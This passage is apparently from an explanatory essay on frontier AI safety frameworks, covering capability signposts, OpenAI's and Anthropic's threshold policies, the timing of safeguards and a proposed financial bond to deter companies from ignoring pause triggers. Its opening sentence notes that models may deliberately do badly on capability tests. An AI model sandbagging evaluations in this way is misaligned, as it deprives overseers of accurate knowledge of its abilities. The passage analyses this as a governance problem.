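Better tests would make signposts easier to interpret, but models may deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming the highest level of ability that the evidence can't rule out. That reduces the chance of missing a danger but produces more false alarms, and companies under competitive pressure may respond by relaxing the standard. Using several signposts helps only if they fail for different reasons. For example, a perfect score on ExploitBench and a time horizon beyond 16 hours are both poor guides to how much more a model can do, because each is at the limit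 of its test.

Companies can gain time by starting to build safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's framework requires this once a model seems likely to reach it. But OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in only about seven months. A safeguard that takes a year to build would have been late even if work had begun at the start of that period. Work that takes this long has to start before a trigger is reached, which is also why Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts and secure their offices now.

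The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it harder for one executive to change the policy suddenly, but the board approved removing the pledge to pause. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

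Mengesha's bond would give a company a financial reason to act. Suppose a pause would cost the company $2 billion, and an outside body would have a 50 per cent chance of establishing that it had passed its trigger and ignored it. Ignoring the trigger would have a higher expected cost than pausing only if the bond exceeded $4 billion. If ambiguous test results cut the chance to 10 per cent, the bond would have to exceed $20 billion. A clearer signpost would therefore allow a smaller bond as well as giving better warning.
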